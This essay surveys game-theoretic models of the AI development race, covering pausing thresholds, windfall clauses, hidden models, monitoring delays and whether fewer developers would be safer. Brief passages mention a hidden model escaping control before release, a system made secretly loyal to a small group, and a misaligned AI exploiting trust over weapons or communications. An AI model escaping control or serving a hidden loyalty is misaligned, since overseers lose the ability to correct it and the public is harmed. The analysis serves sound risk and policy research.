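In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, adds the option that both sides pause. If the rival has paused, a company that builds alone gains *W* if its AI is safe and loses *D* if it isn't. Pausing too is better for the company if the chance of doom is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How much the company would hate to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has paused can't win.

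Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine the option to pause with a model much like Armstrong and colleagues'. They write about states, but the same calculation works for two companies. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing makes a player slower but completely safe. Let *C* be the cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning. For two level players, when the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part, their formulas give these results:

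| Cost of catastrophe | What each player does |
|---|---|
| *C* below 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses only if the other pauses |
| *C* above 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

The chief executive from the last section has a *C* of 20, and would therefore pause even if a rival raced. This result strongly supports the self-preservation argument, but it depends heavily on how much risk a given gain in speed brings. If the same advantage in speed came with a 1% risk instead of 15%, the two thresholds would rise to about 38 and 171, and this chief executive would race whatever the rival did.

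When one player is ahead, the follower can be the reckless one. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, it pauses even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 1.4, but the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, because the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds, in each of which a developer acts safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. Developers earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, or shares it in a tie. A developer that has been unsafe throughout loses everything with probability *p*.

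These developers tend to copy whoever in their population is earning more, rather than working out an equilibrium, so strategies that earn more spread. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

When the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, two simple comparisons settle what happens. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Safe conduct is therefore better for both if *s* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

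*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe conduct spreads only if it also does well against unsafe rivals. Measured as a share of the prize per unit of time, a safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets *s* × (1 − *p*) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safe conduct earns more only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

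If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risk levels between them, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe conduct takes over. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%. Copying the rival's last move doesn't help, because a developer that starts cutting corners one round late has already lost the prize. But when the prize is far away, steady income matters more than finishing first, and both the always-safe and the copying strategies do well at moderate levels of risk.

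The percentages should not be applied to human extinction, because disaster in this model only takes away a developer's earnings. That is why Han and colleagues count universal corner-cutting as the best outcome when the risk is below 33%. They tried a version in which the disaster wipes out a safe rival's earnings too. This made little difference when the prize was close, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. Extinction would also kill the people at the safe developer, which the model leaves out.

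In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that developers behave unsafely less often when a few of them compete with many others and most compete with only a few. This probably gives little reassurance about AGI, because the leading developers all compete directly with one another.

### Sharing the winner's profits

If enmity causes much of the danger, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

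Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *d* be how far a company thinks the donations fall short of winning the prize itself, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × *d*)

For a leader that is 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 1, safety was only 0.2. Suppose both companies value the donations at 60% of a victory, so that *d* is 0.4. A pledge of 87% then reduces the effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65, even though it gives most of the prize away, because the prize is now much more likely to exist. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.52.

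Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs it, so that no company is bound alone. They find that companies generally have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. When capabilities are public and the leader is not already completely safe, some version of the clause benefits everyone as long as *d* is no more than 0.5.

The main difficulty with a windfall clause is making the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with technology this powerful might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also assume that the prize can be divided, which is true of profits but less true of control over a very capable AI. The clause would therefore reassure an executive who fears bankruptcy more than one who fears what a rival would do with AGI.

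### What a single choice leaves out

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model agree about how dangerous each safety level is, but real developers disagree widely. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, suppose the follower wrongly believes that every safety level is only half as dangerous as it really is. When the leader chooses 0.8, the follower thinks that overtaking with a safety level of 0.6 would give it an 80% chance of a safe victory. It values staying behind at only 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675, so it overtakes. The leader can be sure of staying in front only by cutting its safety to 0.2, where the follower could not get ahead even with no precautions. The follower's optimism therefore raises the true chance of disaster from 20% to 80%, even though the leader understands the danger perfectly.

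The teams also know from the start exactly what their precautions achieve, whereas real developers find out as they go. A serious accident might frighten all of them into taking more care, while a series of uneventful releases might convince them that care is unnecessary.

Finally, companies make this choice repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, as each responds to the other's small cuts in safety. But rivals that can see and respond to cuts might also match each other's restraint, or agree to pause, and to resume racing if anyone cheats. A model needs many decisions made at different times to capture this, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can change their speed at any time.

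## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after Amodei had publicly called for slower development. They work out when two companies that care only about profit would restrain each other by watching and responding to each other's speed, without a contract or a government to enforce the restraint. In the finance researcher David Tan's model, by contrast, the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. The results conflict mainly because the two models make different assumptions about the rival.

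### Two companies and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of all the development it has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means limiting the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, which in this model is *g*.

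There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The hazard can rise as the leading company gets further ahead of safety. A catastrophe ends both companies' profits for good.

Until then, each company earns profits at the rate

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

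so *α* measures how much a company gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, which means that both companies' profits rise if they advance together.

Because the hazard can change during a race, the paper summarizes it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth as much to the companies as the changing hazard does. Two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes. The last column gives their values in the paper's main example, where *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half.

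| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

Each cutoff is an amount of growth. In the example, each company's profits grow at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both pace, so pacing together lowers that rate by 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, both companies would rather race even if they trusted each other completely.

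The upper cutoff equals the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The company's speed falls from 1 to 0.5, so it loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 in growth. Above this cutoff, a company in the lead gains by slowing down, whatever its rival does, because slowing down removes the danger until the rival catches up.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, racing remains a possible outcome at some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

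### A slowdown that nobody answers

An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between the cutoffs, so the companies might race or pace. If they start level at the safety threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each company and racing forever is worth 0.3448, relative to its starting profits. Each company would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose one company is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed at which safety advances while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Nobody is in danger during this time, but the leader's profits stop growing because its own progress only just offsets its rival's. The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next.

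| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | (never catches up) | 0.3448 |
| Slows down, then races | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |
| Slows down, then paces | Paces too | 0.3699 |

A leader that is certain its rival will never slow down should therefore race. Slowing down would give up its lead for a short period of safety, and the danger would return once the rival caught up.

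The failed slowdown lowers the leader's value by only about 1.5%, though, while a successful one raises it by about 7%. With these numbers, a leader should try slowing down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to respond. The companies keep racing in this example because each is sure the other will, not because slowing down would be ruinous. A company with a larger lead would have more to lose, because it has to let the rival catch up.

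Companies can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Fudenberg and Koh describe a grim trigger strategy, in which both companies pace until either one stops, then both race forever. They show that this works for a much wider range of profit functions, as long as both companies always prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the hazard is low enough to make the threat believable.

### How much danger it takes

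The units of time in the example are arbitrary, because the result depends on how the hazard compares with the growth the companies would give up. If one unit is a year, companies that both race multiply their profits by about 2.7 every year, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of catastrophe within a year. If one unit is ten years, profits grow by about 11% a year and the chance of catastrophe is about 9% a year.

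AI companies would give up a lot by pacing. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fifty-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, a continuous growth rate of about 1.5 a year. Suppose their future profits would grow that fast if they raced and at half that rate if they paced. Companies interested only in profit could then sustain pacing only if racing carried a hazard of at least 0.75 a year, equivalent to a 53% annual chance of catastrophe. Amodei's estimate was lower, at 10% to 25%, and was not for a single year.

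On these assumptions, the profit motive is far too weak to hold AI companies back. But companies in this model lose only their profits in a catastrophe, while the people who run real companies would also die. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies gave any weight to losses beyond their own profits.

The model can easily include leaders' wish to survive. If a company's leaders consider their own deaths *k* times as bad as losing the company, a catastrophe is 1 + *k* times as bad for them as losing the company alone, and both cutoffs fall by that factor. With a *k* of 40, the lower cutoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.018, so pacing becomes possible once racing carries a risk of roughly 1.8% a year. If the upper cutoff is twice the lower one, as in the paper's example, a leading company would slow down even against a determined racer once the risk reaches about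 3.6% a year.

This supports the self-preservation argument, because leaders who want to live could keep each other to a safe pace at levels of risk that many people in the industry consider plausible. Between the two cutoffs, however, the same leaders could just as well race, since fearing death doesn't help them predict what their rival will do. Their restraint might also weaken over time if the company became much more valuable to them while their fear of death stayed the same.

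### Starting too late

In this model, if the leading AI system is already ahead of safety, a pause leaves the danger in place until safety catches up, and profits stop growing in the meantime. Companies that are too far ahead will therefore prefer to keep racing.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, two level companies would accept a joint pause of at most about 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if one unit is a year. If they had started pacing when they reached the threshold, they could have continued indefinitely. So the same two companies, with the same profits and fear of catastrophe, might pace or race depending on when they first consider pacing.

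The model also assumes that everybody knows exactly where the safety threshold is. If developers disagree, one that thinks the hazard is 0.4 will race against one that thinks it is 0.9. The model further assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, but a long pause in capabilities might slow safety work too.

### Hidden models

In the setup so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately. Real companies see mainly what their rivals release, and a developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A company supposed to be pacing can then race in secret for the length of the delay. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the company that cheated keeps its lead permanently.

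With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the same example, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. A company that cheated for that long would gain a lead of about 0.3, which would make its profits about 36% higher than if the rival had kept up. At a hazard of 0.6, the delay must be shorter than about 0.09. If one unit is a year, these limits are about seven months and one month. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because a company would not gain from racing even in secret.

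In this version, a hidden model is neither profitable nor dangerous until the company releases it. If the model could help with research while still hidden, secret racing would be more attractive because the company would pull ahead faster. The risk of the model escaping control before release would make secret racing less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. They suggest using embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a developer, and name METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as an example. Such access matters because progress inside a company is hard to detect from a distance. Writing in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha points out that a data center training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. He compares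 this to underground nuclear tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out because other countries could not detect them from far away.

But faster detection does not always help. In the earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can never start again, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, each stops by the point where it would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still, because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

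When news of a stop arrives late, both companies would rather stop second. The first to stop loses ground until its rival finds out, while the rival can wait for confirmation. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until a catastrophe is certain. Faster news reduces the disadvantage of stopping first, but also the disadvantage of waiting for the other company to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore upset an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once.

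That last result appears when each company also suspects that its rival may never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies might stop immediately or race until catastrophe. When trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop will probably stop.

### When a bigger catastrophe makes no difference

Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns the moment when someone is about to deploy AGI. The first player to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the AGI is safe and creates value *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player *C*. The expected payoffs are:

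Deploying first: (1 − *S*) × *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *C* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: *S* × *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *C*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *q*) × *C*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them, leaving only the prize and the cost of deployment.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and the loser gets nothing.

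| Cost of catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose whatever they do, yet each still prefers to go first. This happens when the value of AGI falls within a range Tan calls the suicide region. In the example, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and up to 2,512.5 when the loss is 10,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making either player less willing to deploy.

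Tan writes about states, but a model of companies can produce a similar result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The payoff table above leaves out the case where neither player deploys, which would give each of them 0 for now, far better than −130 or −200. Tan omits it deliberately, treating the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Waiting can't protect a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but if the rival would also wait, the player can avoid the danger completely, and then the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal.

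Both players could end up better off by waiting. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe AGI rises with research time, so if a period of research brings it to 80%, a period three times as long would bring it to 99.2%. If both players waited that long and then had an even chance of going first, each would expect to gain about 37, assuming AGI was still worth 100, compared with an average of −165 if they deploy now.

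### A rival that might hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, connects the two approaches and is also about states. Each of two players either develops AGI at its usual pace or accelerates. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*.

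With *A* at 100, *B* at 20, *x* at 0.2 and *c* at 30, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps its usual pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its usual pace** | 60 | 6 |
| **Accelerates** | 54 | 30 |

This is a stag hunt, and restraint can hold whenever *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 24 in this example. If *c* is lower, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

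Suppose the shared cost rises from 30 to 300. Against a rival that keeps its usual pace, accelerating now yields −216, while keeping pace yields 60. Against a rival that accelerates, accelerating is still better by 24 (−240 against −264), because the player bears the shared cost either way. Tan's result is therefore correct for a player facing a rival that will certainly race, but wrong for one facing a rival that might not.

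Both players accelerating remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because a second accelerating player adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating players were more dangerous than one. In the example, restraint would be the better response to an accelerating rival if accelerating too added more than 24 to the shared cost.

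Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, model how rival states respond to each other when choosing whether to race or pause. They describe four kinds of race. In Subversion, a follower exploits the leader's pause. In Preemption, both states race for fear of coming second. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

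Safe Harmony is possible because a player that pauses might still win, and its AI would then be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the total danger even when the rival races.

This depends on luck having some influence on who wins. Players who are level pause whatever their rival does if the harm from a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times the value of winning. Doubling the paper's measure of uncertainty lowers this threshold to 2.2. Making defeat less painful lowers it by less, from 8.9 to 5.9 if losing without a catastrophe is worth 30% as much as winning.

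The four models give different answers to the question of whether a larger catastrophe makes a developer more careful:

| Model | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Not considered | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | Yes, if the developer is ahead |

A frightening accident would therefore have different effects in the two models. Tan expects a limited disaster to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers share the prize or risk a large deposit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both companies that the hazard was 0.9 instead of 0.4 would make pacing possible where it had been impossible.

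### Which assumptions fit AI companies

Tan's players make one irreversible decision, and then the game ends. AI companies have so far released new systems every few months, watched how rivals responded and changed their plans. They can also withdraw a system that causes trouble. Fudenberg and Koh's model describes this better. Tan's would fit a system that could resist being switched off, or one that gave its developer a permanent lead.

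His assumption that second place is worth nothing doesn't fit the current industry, because companies that lose the lead stay in business. Coming second can even have advantages. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, although a first-mover advantage can also make them deploy too early.

A prize for second place makes going first less attractive, but the catastrophe still plays no part in Tan's calculation. In the example with AGI worth 100, the loser would have to get almost 44% of the value before a player preferred to let its rival deploy. Companies that share a market fairly evenly might come close to this split, but a company that expected AGI to put its rivals out of business would not.

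The result is most sensitive to the assumption that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Even a one-point difference in the chance of safety can deter a player from going first if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Suppose that a player lets its rival go first, and the rival uses the extra time to raise the chance of safety from 80% to 81%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, going first is still better for the player, by 60. If the loss is 10,000, waiting is better by 30.

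The difference can also make a greater fear of catastrophe a reason to hurry, if a company thinks itself safer than its rivals. A player that believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 75%, gains an extra 50 from going first when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and an extra 500 when it would mean a loss of 10,000. Tan calls this extra gain the saviour premium.

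How certain a company is that its rival will race depends on what it can see of the rival's work. Inspections would help while nobody is close to AGI. Tan warns that they could have the opposite effect once someone is close, because a company that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The threat of renewed racing also becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and the players earn something each round until it does. Suppose the values are the same as before but with a shared cost of 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each player earns 5 a round if both keep their usual pace, 2 if both accelerate, and 8 if it accelerates alone.

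If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, keeping to the usual pace is worth 105. Accelerating, and then facing a rival that accelerates forever, is worth about 76, so the threat of retaliation deters acceleration. If the chance is one in two, the figures are 65 and 67, and accelerating becomes the better choice because the race will probably end before the retaliation does much harm. Companies could keep each other in check for years and still accelerate once they believe that AGI is only a round or two away.

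## What one careful company can change, and whether fewer developers would be safer

Companies find it hardest to keep each other in check just before AGI, when little time is left to punish a rival that speeds up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this period. It compares three companies racing with the same three under a common rule that limits every developer at once.

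### Three companies in the dangerous period

The period runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up.

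A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
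| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, and set the value of a head start so that they would choose to spend that much. The other rows are results for the same companies under a rule that maximized their joint profits.

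Real companies seem unlikely to wait almost six years. Waiting does little harm to companies in the model because the interest rate is only 3% a year and Gan leaves out what they earn from customers in the meantime. Computing power also doubles every six months, however little research anyone does. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, which is why 0.06% of it is enough. Danger might also make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2025 finding by Growiec and Prettner that people discount the future more heavily as existential risk rises. The 12-month rule is probably closer to what companies would accept, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

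### Why they go so fast

A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by enough. With *N* companies, the reduction it demands is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is the monthly interest rate (0.25%), *κ* is the advantage from a month's head start (7.5%), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25%.

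The first term contains an externality, because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry but keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. The second term represents the contest for the prize, which one company can win only at the others' expense.

The contest between companies and each company's disregard for part of the danger it creates both raise the chance of catastrophe, but how much of the increase is attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each company first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The two pressures multiply each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger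 gives every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe from racing.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in danger a racer demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the damage, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
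| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, companies' disregard for harm to others does slightly more damage than the competition between them. If the risk of catastrophe is below about 12%, the companies would spend more than half their computing on capability research even with no prize for winning. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If those estimates are right, companies may be moving fast mainly because a profit-seeking company sees too little danger to itself to wait, and making the race less competitive would not slow them much.

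### When one company slows down

Suppose one of the three companies restrains itself and the other two adjust. Gan's results, with a racing risk of 75%, are:

| Careful company's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the careful company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

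One company's restraint achieves a bit more than a quarter of what the same restraint by all three would. Most of that comes from removing its own share of the danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the careful company's near-total restraint would still have cut the risk to 61%, so the rivals' slowing down accounts for only the last four percentage points of the reduction.

If one company slows down, its rivals might speed up. When one of three equal companies slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps after losing. With five equal companies, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times what a losing company keeps.

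Restraint also puts the company that tries it at a disadvantage. By Gan's formulas, a company that cuts its research share to 0.06% reduces its chance of winning from one in three to about 1%. It is more likely to survive, but its expected value still falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three companies followed a common rule, each one's expected value would more than triple.

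These calculations leave out the leaders' own lives. At a 75% risk, even a weak wish to survive should make leaders slow down, whatever their rivals do. They would rather slow down alone than keep racing if they counted dying as a loss only a little more than half as large as the value of a company that had lost the race. Six companies of this kind are not visibly slowing down alone, which suggests that their leaders think the danger is much smaller or expect to be safer than their rivals.

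### More companies and fewer

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Each new company gives every other company one more rival to take the prize from, and each company then takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. In another version of the model, each new company also adds its own danger. Each company may then race less hard as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises.

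Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar result with a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms race when the market is large enough, even if AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it might as well take part and hope to win. She and her colleagues find that a firm which can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down. Gan's results make that less certain, since rivals' response depends on the size of the prize.

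Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few competitors, it also reduces the danger, because firms use the extra resources for safety work as well as speed. It increases the danger once there are enough competitors to make AGI's expected value negative. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than simply restricting everyone's computing power.

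In the extreme case of a single developer (*N* = 1), Gan's formula leaves only the interest rate, so the company would choose the same slow pace as three companies under a common rule.

Merging the developers would make them consider the danger they pose to each other but not the danger to everyone else, so a company without rivals can still be reckless with other people's lives. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a monopolist deploys at the right time for society only if the share of the possible harm it bears equals its share of the benefits. A company that keeps a tenth of the benefits but could pay for only a hundredth of the harm would deploy too early even without competitors.

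### A single project

A single project would also be less exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic of several developers could no longer go ahead without the others. But whoever fought hardest to run the only AGI project might well be more confident than average, and there would be no competitor to show that a slower approach works.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines in detail whether Western projects should merge, and concludes, very tentatively, that centralizing would probably do more harm than good. Merging to end the race between Western companies might help less than it seems to, because teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivalry also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to appear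 more responsible than their competitors.

A merger would remove many of the outsiders who have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. One project is easier to guard than five, and a government would probably help protect it, but it would attract more determined thieves and perhaps earlier attacks. If its safeguards failed, no other Western developer would have comparable systems to respond with.

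Forethought worries most that a small group could use a single AGI project to seize power. A company with competitors has to sell access to its best models or lose customers, so outsiders can use those models too. A lone project could keep its best system to itself. Someone could also more easily make that system secretly loyal to them, because fewer independent experts would be able to detect it. The project's charter could require outside audits and wide access, but its leaders could drop those requirements more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

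A power grab would also make misalignment more dangerous. People who used AI to overthrow a government would have to trust it with weapons, communications or both, and a system with goals of its own could exploit that trust.

How bad a merger looks depends heavily on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. The writers at Forethought put that risk below 10%, so eliminating it would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than ten percentage points, and a modest increase in the chance of dictatorship could outweigh that. In Gan's main case, going from three companies to one cuts the risk by 69 percentage points, and in his milder case by 21. Someone who believed the 75% figure could accept a great deal of concentrated power to avoid a catastrophe. Even then, a common rule would reduce the risk by the same amount and leave several companies to watch each other, so the case for a merger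 is strongest if no such rule can be enforced.

Forethought describes some arrangements between these extremes. One would require a central body to approve the training of any much more capable model. Another would require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together.

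Selling weights to rivals would work partly by making it harder to pull ahead. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could gain a lead and each company's research would raise the danger equally for all. Gan assumes that all companies are equally careful, so the model leaves out Scott Alexander's worry that openness helps the most careless developer. Real companies would also publish late, hold some findings back, and inform foreign competitors.

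### A careful company that joins the race

Anthropic chose to build frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are dangerous, studying them may be the only way to get convincing evidence of it. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems.

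The opposing argument predates Anthropic. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong post from OpenAI's early years, points out that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time over anything really dangerous. OpenAI's founders wanted to make AI safer, but they took that time away by creating a credible competitor.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when this would happen. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, in a race where enmity is 0.25, can choose a safety level of 0.8. If a newcomer with the same enmity arrives only 0.05 behind, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front. A newcomer with an enmity of 0.05 would not force any cut, because it would rather let a careful leader win than take risks to overtake it. But the leader has to know that the newcomer's enmity is low, and a company that raises billions of dollars to compete will struggle to convince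 anyone of that.

Gan's figures suggest that the harm from joining depends on how many companies are already racing. The risk is 6% with one company. A second adds 47 percentage points, a third 22, and a fourth 6, while a fifth adds nothing because the others are already going as fast as they can. These newcomers are no more careful than the rest. A safety-minded company would have to make up for the added danger through its example, its research or its influence on law.

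Its example is probably the weakest of the three. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and public models had narrowed. Holding back may have delayed the race by some months, but other companies did not adopt the practice. The strategy also conflicts with itself, because a company that sets an example by going slowly will not stay at the frontier for long.

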